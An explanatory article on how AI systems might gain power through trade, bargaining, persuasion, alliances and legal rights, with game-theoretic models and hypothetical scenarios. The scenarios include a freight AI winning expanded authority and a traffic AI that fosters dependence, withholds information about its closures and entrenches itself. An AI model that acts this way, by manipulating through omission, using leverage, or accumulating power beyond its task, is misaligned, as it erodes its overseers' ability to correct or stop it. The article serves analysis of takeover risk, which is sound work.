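# Power-seeking by AI systems through bargaining and influence over human decision makers

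## What it means for an AI system to gain power by dealing with people

In writing on AI safety, power-seeking means behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps more power than people have granted it for a task. Common examples are breaking into computers and resisting being switched off. A system could also gain power with people's agreement, by selling them something they want, advising them, warning them of the consequences of refusing, or finding allies among them. It would then need the cooperation of decision makers, who are people whose choices commit an organisation or a state, such as officials, board members or engineers with access rights.

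Suppose a freight company uses an AI system to plan its routes and purchases. The plans save money, and the managers want more of them. The system truthfully reports that it could plan further ahead with twice the computing power, and that waiting for a human signature delays each purchase by two days. The managers double the computing budget and stop requiring a signature for purchases under $50,000. A year later they raise the limit. The managers agreed to each change without being deceived, but the system can now do more and the company has fewer ways to stop it.

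Whether this is a problem depends on what the system does next. If it keeps planning freight, the company has made a good bargain. If it is misaligned, meaning that it acts on goals its developers and users did not intend, the managers have given it more power to pursue those goals. They could not have told which was the case from its request for more computing power.

### Power, and whose power it is

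Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, through resources, authority or other people's cooperation. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a definition precise enough for formal proofs, on which an agent has more power when it can choose among a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The freight system clearly gained power by this definition, because it can still wait for a signature but can now also buy without one.

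The word "wants" here does not imply a human-like desire for dominance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a system that manages a supply chain and comes to prefer backup suppliers and dedicated computers, and to resist shutdown at critical times, only because these things help the supply chain run. It also cites an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents earned points only for hiding or finding, but the hiders still learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers.

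One party can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Once people want different things and will not defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous. The freight company example includes both kinds of gain. The extra computing power may cost the managers only money, but they lost some of their own power when they gave up the right to stop a purchase.

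A person who gains power by using an AI system is a different case, which Grey and Segerie class as misuse. If the freight system argues for a division head's budget because he told it to, he is the one who gains power. The two cases differ in who chooses what the new money or authority will be used for. Real cases will often be mixed. A manager whose career depends on the system's results has his own reasons to defend its budget, and people who try to seize power with AI might hand much of it to the system in the process.

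### Why so many goals would favour power

The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. Money, computing power and continued operation would help a system whether it was trying to cure a disease or corner a market. An observer could therefore guess that a system would have a use for them without knowing its final goals.

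Tarsney proves versions of this. He supposes an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning it picks whatever gives the best average result by its own scoring of outcomes. He draws that scoring at random, with no bias towards any particular outcome. If the agent has to choose between two positions, and one allows everything the other does and something more, it is more likely to pick the larger position, because it can lose nothing by doing so and may gain. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent picks it with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

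But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that, unless we know something about how an agent got its goals, no ranking by power can determine which of any two positions the agent is more likely to prefer. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable will care about ruling out a few disasters, while one that finds nearly every outcome poor will care about reaching a few rare successes. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and fairly little in a world where even the strongest actors have rivals and seeking more power is risky. Bargaining belongs mainly to that second world, because deals usually require giving something up and an agent with near-absolute power would have little need for them.

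Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that does not imply he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He is also unpersuaded by theorems that count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour keeping its options open, because the number of possible rearrangements does not show how easily the agent could have had those values. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite values.

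This depends on how well training instils such scruples. Thorstad grants that training can leave a system with goals nobody intended, but notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to suppose that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, rejected a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act over a long task with real resources.

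Thorstad's objection is also harder to apply to bargaining. A person whose morals keep her from robbing a bank can still ask for a raise, and Thorstad himself says he hopes to be paid every month. A fairly decent AI system might likewise refuse to steal but see nothing wrong with a larger budget. So the case for expecting AI systems to seek power through deals needs only his middle claim, which is much easier to believe than the catastrophic one. The middle claim also supports a milder conclusion, since asking for a budget falls far short of takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back.

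Other work reaches a similar conclusion. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires they have. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence against Gallow, but concedes that knowing the direction of a tendency without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction."

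### Trade, threat, honest persuasion and manipulation

An AI system can influence people in four ways, all of which can easily occur in one conversation. It can trade, offering something they want in return for something it wants. It can threaten to make them worse off unless they comply. It can also change what they believe or do, either through honest persuasion, which gives them true information and sound reasons, or through manipulation, which deceives them or exploits their weaknesses.

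It is hard to tell a threat from a statement of terms. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes them by whether the speaker would have reason to carry out the stated action when the time came. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only describing its own incentives. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents may have no reason to strike once the employer has refused, and announces the strike only to get the employer to concede.

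An AI system might threaten to stop work unless it gets more computing power. This is ordinary bargaining if the system has a better use for its time and is free to take it, but coercion if stopping would gain it nothing. It also matters whether the system was entitled to withhold the work. A contractor may decline the next job, but a system that stops running a hospital's wards takes away something the hospital already had.

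An AI system can seek power through lawful, honest trade, even when its customers all gain and none of them is coerced. Whether it does depends on what its owners authorised. A system told to run a shop stays within its task if it hands over the takings. It goes beyond that task if it builds up a reserve nobody asked for so that it can later buy what its owners might refuse it.

Honest persuasion can become manipulation through omission. The freight system correctly told its managers that signatures added two days. Suppose that, to avoid weakening its case, it didn't mention that signatures had also caught three bad purchases that year. Everything it said would be true, but the managers would be misled, which is manipulation under the definition above. Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, for example by showing audited accounts, which favours an honest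 adviser if somebody asks for proof.

The hardest case to classify is an adviser that gives good advice until people cannot do without it. No single piece of advice is manipulative, and the system never makes a threat. But a freight company that relies on such a system might let its human planners go, and after a few years nobody there could plan a week's routes by hand. The system would then have leverage, the ability to make the other side worse off by withholding something or harming it directly. This is power-seeking if the system steered the company towards that dependence, for instance by discouraging it from keeping a planner or two. If the managers became dependent without such steering, the system has gained power without seeking it, though the company's position in the next negotiation is equally weak.

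### The arithmetic of a bargain

Bargaining means agreeing on how to divide something both sides want, with or without explicit talks. Suppose an AI system and the people it deals with have 100 units to divide, in money or anything that works like money. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they fail to agree, which in this example is 20 for the AI and 40 for the people. Agreement then creates a surplus of 100 − 20 − 40 = 40. If they split the surplus equally, each side gets 20 more than it would without a deal, so the AI gets 40 and the people get 60.

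Now suppose the people's fallback drops to 10 because the AI can cut off something they rely on. The surplus grows to 70, and each side gets 35 on top of its fallback, which leaves the AI with 55 and the people with 45. The AI has gained 15 without carrying out any threat. Both sides sign willingly, and an auditor could not tell from the agreement that anything was wrong.

The equal split is a special case of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few conditions single out one agreement. No other agreement may be better for both sides, a symmetrical situation must have a symmetrical result, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen must leave the result alone. The agreement that meets them is the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible:

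maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, what they would get without one. Neither side may end up below its fallback. In the first example the product is (40 − 20) × (60 − 40) = 400, and any other division of the 100 gives less. When the sides divide money this way, the AI's share is 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and the people's.

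| Situation | AI's fallback | People's fallback | Surplus | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| People's fallback falls | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| AI finds a better alternative | 50 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Threat that would also hurt the AI | 5 | 10 | 85 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

The formula gives the same result for an AI that honestly finds another buyer for its work as for one that extorts its partner, and the people end up with 45 in both rows. The split also doesn't depend on why the people's fallback fell, so the company that let its planners go is in the same row as the company under threat. In the last row, the AI would lose 15 by carrying out its threat, but making the threat still leaves it better off than when it started, because the people would lose 30.

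Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without consent, so it does not strictly cover the rows in which the AI pushes the people's fallback down. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats, where each side chooses what it would do if talks failed and those choices fix the disagreement point. The 1950 model also assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. A manager facing an AI system may well be none of these. When the parties have no money to even things out, the solution need not be an equal split. In Nash's own example of two men bartering small goods, one gains 12 units by his own measure and the other gains 5 by his.

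Bargaining power means the advantages, including greater skill or a better position, that win one side a larger share of the gains from agreement. One such advantage is patience, since a side that delay hurts less can hold out for better terms. Another, which Schelling studies, is the ability to commit first. He points out that both sides prefer any division between their fallbacks to no deal, so each could always be talked into conceding a little more, and the side that visibly can't concede more has the advantage. Suppose the AI in the starting example could bind itself to accept nothing below 59. The people would then have to choose between 41 with a deal and 40 without one, and they would take the 41 if they care only about the amount.

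Intelligence does not guarantee bargaining strength. Schelling warns that skill in debate and greater resources can even be a handicap, since a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn man. An AI system would need to commit itself to a position in a way that people could check. People would also need to believe its promises, because a deal that benefits both sides can still fail if one of them will later have reason to break it.

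## The view that an AI could rise through allies, advice and deals

A bargainer with a weak fallback can still end up with a large share if each agreement leaves it better placed for the next. Some writers on AI risk think an AI system could rise from assistant to ruler in this way. Their case has five premises:

1. An AI system starts with few resources of its own, so it needs people to act for it.
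2. Some of those people gain privately by helping.
3. Each deal brings access that makes the next one easier.
4. No single step looks like a takeover.
5. By the time people see the result, they may be unable to reverse it.

All five are at least partly empirical, though nobody could safely test the last one in full.

### What would refute each premise

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world on its own. It can't sit on a board or appoint a judge. The premise that an AI needs people has already failed for some resources. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in 2026, acquired resources and hacked other companies, all without anyone's agreement. But hacking does not confer legal authority, so an AI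 still needs people for offices, contracts and votes. If it could get those without people too, allies, advice and deals would matter less, but people would be no safer.

There is good reason to expect that people would help such an AI willingly. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. He compares this to a market maker, who profits by arranging trades that buyers and sellers both want. An AI that was very good at finding such actions could choose the ones that also benefited itself. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that trusting the AI will be in the listener's interest, so it will be hard to notice when something is wrong. Helpers would also keep their gains while others shared the risk. For example,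 a manager promoted for the system's work keeps the promotion, but if the system is misaligned, everyone suffers the harm. People would not have this reason to help if they could get the same benefits without conceding anything, perhaps by using a competing system that required no extra access.

The claim that deals build on one another is more doubtful. In the earlier example, there are 100 units to divide, and the AI's fallback is 20 while the people's is 40. If the AI keeps half of its gain from each deal, as savings or reputation, its fallback for the next deal rises. Its share then goes from 40 to 45 to about 49 and approaches 60, but never passes it, because the people would walk away rather than take less than 40. The AI can get more only if the people's fallback falls, as it does when a company lets its human planners go. So the premise would fail if organisations maintained their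 alternatives and regularly cancelled old permissions.

Whether the steps look harmless depends on how many of them a person sees. The person who approves a system's ninth request may never have seen the other eight. An auditor with the full list might spot a pattern, and if auditors reliably did so in time, the premise that the steps look harmless would fail. But an honest and useful system would build up much the same list. A system might also gain influence without having a plan that an auditor could find. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system.

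People can usually get out of a bad bargain by withdrawing their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how that check could disappear. Leaders who want to seize power need human supporters, but they could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The paper is concerned with human usurpers, but if the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the leader would also have no human supporters to turn to. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a related danger, a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. A company can test whether it could still back out by running without the AI system for a week, but a whole society can't easily do this, and passing the test today would be weak evidence that backing out will still be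 possible in five years.

### People with AI advisers against people without them

An AI might also gain power alongside a faction already competing for it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers, rather than a conflict between humans and robots. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. He drew the idea from the conquistadors, whose small forces won largely through diplomacy.

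Kokotajlo thinks such an AI would need only about the same edge in cunning over its opponents as the conquistadors had over theirs, not the ability to talk anyone into anything. It might need no new physical technology, and it might be only somewhat better than other AI systems that people still controlled. He adds that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

He also writes that the advisers "somehow" become rulers, which leaves out the hardest step. A faction that has just won has strong reason to keep its power. Perhaps its members could not safely dismiss the advisers, because each relied on them to protect his position from the others. A commander who checked every piece of advice might also have lost to one who didn't, so the winners would tend to be people already used to obeying their advisers.

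In Kastner's scenario, a chief executive is well placed to take credit for the benefits that an AI system called Agent-5 seems to bring. Kastner replaced the military coup in an earlier version with a gradual political rise, reasoning that a system able to defeat the army could probably find a subtler way. Agent-5 is superhuman at politics, but Kastner tentatively thinks that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the system also knew in great detail what everyone wanted.

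The choice of faction would matter a lot. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could stop the company. These are largely gut estimates about human rulers, but a misaligned AI adviser would face the same obstacle, since it can't rule through a faction that loses.

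### Linch's case for worrying about persuasion

Linch argued in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026) that superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. He thinks AI persuasion is within the human range today and is reasonably likely to go well beyond it soon. Superhuman persuasion could also do great harm without a takeover, for instance by leading people to believe false things while they decide how to handle superhuman AI.

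Linch uses "persuasion" to mean directed manipulation and social influence. This includes lying, pressure, and choosing true facts to mislead, as well as changing what people feel, what they pay attention to, and what they expect others to do. If every general comes to think that the others support a coup, for example, they may all join it and make the belief true. Linch also counts flattery that a system produces because of its training, without any intention of its own. He leaves out unskilled coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone, and unskilled financial inducement. His argument therefore covers skilled diplomacy but not every threat or payment that might help an AI gain power.

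Superhuman persuasion, in his sense, means being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways, such as being better at politics than Bill Clinton and at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. It does not mean hypnosis. Current systems are well short of that standard outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts them somewhere between the median person and the median professional overall. He gives more weight to how little they seem to have affected the real world than to their success in experiments.

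Others doubt that the gap will close quickly. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* holds that a small advantage over humans in persuasion could be enough, but its author has since become a bit more sceptical that AI will have one soon. Skill at persuasion has long affected how many children a person has, so evolution may already have made humans very good at it.

Linch wrote most of the article before reports in November 2026 that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, and he now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview also from November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

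If automated research comes first, a system might become enormously capable inside a data centre before it had won over anyone outside, and it would then need less help from people. But people at the developer would still decide whether the research continued, and persuading those few could matter more than persuading the public. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *Persuasion Undermining Control*, asked researchers which scenarios of this kind were riskiest. The answers were very mixed because the researchers disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is.

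### Why seeking influence is usually a gamble

Even a system that could gain influence would need a reason to try. In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that whether it tries depends on four things: how content it is with its best alternative, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing. He gives the example of an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million. She may decide not to steal it because she likes her job, hates lying or is afraid of being caught.

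Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed. The system can then largely ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its scruples allow, so even a mild preference for power could be enough to make it try. Power-seeking is "non-easy" when it has a real chance of success but could well fail, and then all four considerations matter.

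For the most part, gaining influence is not easy, because it depends on other people's choices. Officials can refuse, change their minds, lose their jobs or report the offer. A system that could count on every official to agree would already have most of the power it was seeking.

A system can seek influence through many small bets, which is one advantage influence has over a coup. Suppose the system scores its present position at 10, a successful coup at 80 and a failed one at −50. A coup would be worth trying only if its chance of success were above about 46%. Asking to read a database might score 14 if the answer is yes and 9 if it is no, because a refusal would reduce trust in the system only a little. That request is worth making if the chance of a yes is above 20%.

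A plan made of small steps still needs each step to succeed. If it needs five people to agree and each has an 80% chance of doing so, all five agree only 33% of the time. If the system can ask each of them twice at the same odds, the figure rises to 82%. In practice, a person who has refused once may be harder to persuade, especially if they know that others refused too. Organisations could therefore make such plans much harder to carry out by keeping a shared record of what a system has asked for and who said no.

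Carlsmith points out that a system taking this route must also care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it, and must stick to its plan in the meantime. He sees no strong commercial argument for systems with unlimited time horizons, although a task such as helping a company grow over five years needs a fairly long one.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, warns that a system might judge its chances of success poorly. Training could give it a tendency to seek power for its own sake, and it might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. It could then do real damage while pursuing a plan that could not have succeeded.

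### From a first favour to entrenched authority

Suppose a transport ministry uses an AI system to forecast traffic, and training has led the system to pursue accurate forecasts for their own sake. The system could forecast traffic most easily if it controlled the traffic.

The system finds a mistake in another department's bridge budget and tells a deputy director the evening before a meeting, where she wins the argument. She could have told the system to work only on traffic, but the mistake was real and catching it saved public money.

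The AI then tells the deputy director, truthfully, that it could catch more mistakes if it could read the ministry's contracts. The security officer could refuse to approve this, but the deputy director is about to become director, her reason is sound, and his only objection is a vague unease.

Over the next two years her former aides take over four other offices and bring the system with them. The head of a fifth office refuses to use it. His budget requests arrive later than his colleagues' and contain more errors. He loses money to them two years running, and in the third year he gives in and starts using the system.

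One winter, floods close roads faster than officials can redirect traffic, so the minister lets the system open and close roads itself, subject to a human veto. In spring, a parliamentary committee can let the emergency rule lapse, but makes it permanent after learning that officials used the veto eleven times and made delays worse in nine of those cases. Nobody asks how many of the system's closures were necessary, and the system does not report this.

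Six years after the first favour, drivers complain that side roads keep closing for no obvious reason. The system is closing them because the traffic on a closed road is perfectly predictable. A new minister wants to take back control. Her officials tell her, correctly, that training human controllers would take two years and that accidents would rise in the meantime. The heads of all five offices, whose careers now depend on the system, advise her to wait. She could still overrule them, so this is not a takeover, but doing so would hurt her politically before the next election, and her successor would get the benefit.

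The security officer could easily have stopped all this but had the least reason to, and by the time the minister has a good reason, refusing has become much harder. The least likely part of the story is that the system keeps the same odd goal for six years, when developers release new models several times a year. The plan would end unless each replacement inherited the goal along with the access. The story also assumes that nobody outside the ministry uses a capable AI system of their own to ask why the side roads are closed.

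## The view that trade and law would keep people and AI at peace

The traffic system in that story could not own anything or sign a contract, so it could pursue its goals only by steering the people around it. Some writers think AI systems would be less dangerous if they had a lawful way to pursue goals of their own. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for this view in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They propose that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can.

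The proposal is meant for misaligned systems of moderate power, whose abilities fall in a wide range around human level. Such a system could win or lose a fight with people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which could overpower people at little risk and may need nothing from them. If those arrive first, they write, rights will make no difference, because "We are dead either way." Rights would also change little for weak systems that people can reliably switch off.

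### Why present law could lead to a fight

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein think owners of misaligned systems would have strong reasons to do so. A system that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%, and any computing power a system spends on its own goals is a loss to the owner. The system can't achieve its goals if the owner deletes it. If it resists, police and governments will probably side with the owner, so it has reason to see them as opponents too.

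They model this as a game between two players, people and AI, each of which either attacks or ignores the other. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, since a half-measure would invite retaliation. For people, it could be as simple as shutting the system down or retraining it. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and then the people's:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
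| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects people to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

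Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on large assumptions, including that striking is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows what would follow if relations were this bad, but does not estimate how likely that is.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much in this game. It already expects people to delete it if they can, so a fine or a ban would hardly make its prospects worse.

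### Why a right not to be harmed would do less

The law could instead forbid people to delete AI systems without need, much as cruelty laws protect animals, but still let owners make a system work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under these conditions an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500, while the people exploiting it get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so the two sides stay at peace while people exploit the AI.

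This peace is fragile, though. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but if they did, the AI would do better to attack, so no version of the right could keep the peace. Even with the original numbers, people who grew kinder and stopped exploiting the AI would put themselves in danger.

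The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. People would have to give up whatever this right gives the AI, so they would always be tempted to take it back. The temptation would be greatest if they expected the AI to grow stronger, because they might then prefer to attack while they could still win.

### How contracts turn one encounter into many

Both sides gain from trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a completed sale is worth 3 to each side and no sale is worth 1 to each. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps her money gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so nobody sells. If courts make cheats pay damages and costs, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

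People and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because whoever won a war would leave no court able to enforce it. But a court could enforce a series of deals in which, for example, an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Otherwise, its customers could threaten it to get better terms.

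Each exchange earns each side only 3, but an attack can happen only once and ends trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Peaceful trade is now the best outcome for both.

This leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if each exchange counts for more than 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series never adds up to 5,000. That threshold is a steep discount of about 20% a year for partners who trade every day, but only 0.06% a year for partners who trade once a year.

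The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real system would presumably keep its earnings, so it would lose only future trade by attacking. A long record of peaceful trade is therefore less reassuring than it appears in the model.

The prospect of trade does not remove the fear of attack. A side that expects the other to attack should still attack first. If peaceful trade is worth just over 5,000 in total, each side should risk it only when it is about 99.9% sure that the other will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, each side needs to be only a little more than about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein think the law could create this confidence, especially if people granted AI systems rights early, while people could still dominate them and were visibly giving something up. Goldstein discusses the problem of trust in a separate paper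 on war between people and AI.

People would also need something to sell to AI. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because it would rather use its computing power to find primes. This reasoning holds if the AI is short of chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. There is also a formal proof that the gains from trade vanish once AI no longer needs people.

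Some evidence from human trade supports their view. They cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies looked at groups of people who were not about to stop needing each other, whereas AI systems might stop needing people.

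### Earning instead of taking

Others make the case without game theory. They argue that an AI system that doesn't share people's values may still do what they want if they pay it. A system that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If it were far more capable than people, it would earn far more than they do. It would have little reason to attempt a coup to get what it could buy, because the coup might fail and any ally it recruited could expose it.

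On this view, people would live on their capital and public benefits, like pensioners. AI systems would respect people's property partly out of habit, having learned human legal customs, and partly because they could not plan far ahead if owners might lose everything. They would also become obsolete as newer models appeared, so they would not want it to become normal for the strong to take property from the obsolete.

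But wages can only buy what people are willing to sell, and people have good reason not to sell an AI, at any price, a guarantee that nobody could ever retrain it. The point about obsolescence is also weaker if each new model shares the old one's goals, because the old one could then willingly leave everything to its successor.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues for relying on law over shared values. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery. They would hardly look for a country whose people were weak and stupid, or choose one by reading a survey of its citizens' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice becomes more like deciding where to retire, and the most important thing is that the locals respect a pensioner's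 property. He thinks people would be safest if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people and robots should live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. He grants that richer robots might outbid people for scarce things such as sea views. After cars arrived, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, but he thinks modest savings and secure property rights could protect people's descendants from the same fate. He also concedes that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law that protected everyone else.

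*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that shared values would in principle be far better than trade. Being able to buy from the world economy is good, but it would be much better if the world economy wanted above all to please you. That is true, but it helps little if nobody knows how to give an AI such values reliably.

A more serious difficulty is that a legal system can protect most owners while failing some of them. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich Jewish merchants and took their wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The prospect of such damage to trade is supposed to deter theft, but it did not deter the inquisitors, perhaps because others bore most of the losses.

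### Closer ties and other players

A later extension of Salib and Goldstein's model varies how much the AI and people depend on each other, and replaces "people" with a particular laboratory or state. Each game still has only two players. The AI's payoff again comes first:

| Situation | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only the other side attacks | Neither attacks | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
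| Moderate economic ties | 500, 500 | 4,000, 0 | 0, 3,000 | 3,500, 3,500 | Fight |
| Deep economic ties | 500, 500 | 3,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | Peace or fight |
| New AI and its laboratory | 200, 500 | 1,500, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | Peace or fight |
| Established AI and its laboratory | 800, 800 | 5,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | Fight |
| AI in a state's security services | 700, 1,000 | 1,800, 400 | 200, 1,500 | 3,500, 3,500 | Peace or fight |

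The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how an AI's dependence on its developer affects whether it attacks. A new AI would lose most of its support by attacking its developer. Once it has other sources of money and computing power, attack becomes its dominant strategy, even though peace is worth as much as before. This is a problem for the view that trade keeps the peace, because earning money is one way an AI can stop depending on its developer.

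The extension also gives the AI and the state one middle option each. The state can grant the AI more resources over time and a limited political voice, perhaps 15% of the seats in the legislature, while keeping it dependent on people for its upkeep. The AI can make itself costly to remove by becoming useful in many places, keeping backups and winning over agencies and firms. If both choose these options, they get 4,800 each, the best result available to either, so the best peace in this game is one in which the AI has entrenched itself, much as the traffic system did. Mutual attack also remains stable, though only just, because neither side would gain by changing course alone.

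### Whether lawful wealth is a danger

The right to own property would let an AI system buy computing power, weapons and influence in government. Salib and Goldstein give several replies to this objection.

Supporters of this view argue that an AI able to defeat people would still keep the peace as long as trade was worth more to it than victory. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting and would prefer a settlement that gave it more. But a settlement could still leave people with very little. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people could expect 8%, so both would gain from a settlement that gave people barely more than 8%.

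Salib and Goldstein also say that rights would at worst delay a fight, because without rights a fight is practically certain. They think rights add to the danger only if a moderately powerful system uses them to become so powerful that it no longer fears people or gains from trading with them. This reply holds only if the original matrix is right. If many misaligned systems without rights would obey, or would resist and fail, then granting rights gives up a fair chance of keeping control to avoid a fight that might never have happened.

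To stop a system from growing that powerful, they would attach duties to its rights. It could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to record what it used its computing power for. They would also deny it broad rights to privacy and to copy itself, though they take no firm view on whether it should vote. Because a breach might not yet have harmed anyone, penalties would depend on how far it helped the system escape control. Penalties could work on a system that owns property because it has something to lose. People could also discourage an attack by building an off switch that worked some of the time, or a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

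The ban on political influence would be the hardest of these duties to enforce. An AI system that employed 50,000 people in one region would matter to every politician there, even if it never gave any of them money.

Salib and Goldstein expect that if giving AI systems rights turned out to be a mistake, people would unite to override those rights, probably after some AI systems had done something very frightening. They may be right about a failed coup, but AI systems that accumulated power lawfully might never do anything frightening enough to unite people against them.

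The share of wealth that AI systems own is a poor guide to whether people have lost control. Suppose the systems owned half of a country's businesses, but parliament could still tax or break up those businesses, or end the systems' rights, without causing more hardship than voters would accept. People would have lost relative power but kept control. Now suppose the systems owned only a tenth of the businesses, but these included the power grid and the company that ran the courts' software, and every political party relied on donors who depended on the systems. Parliament could then no longer change the terms on which the systems held their property, even if nobody had broken a law. Peaceful accumulation should count as a loss of human control once parliament loses that ability, even if it is not yet a takeover.

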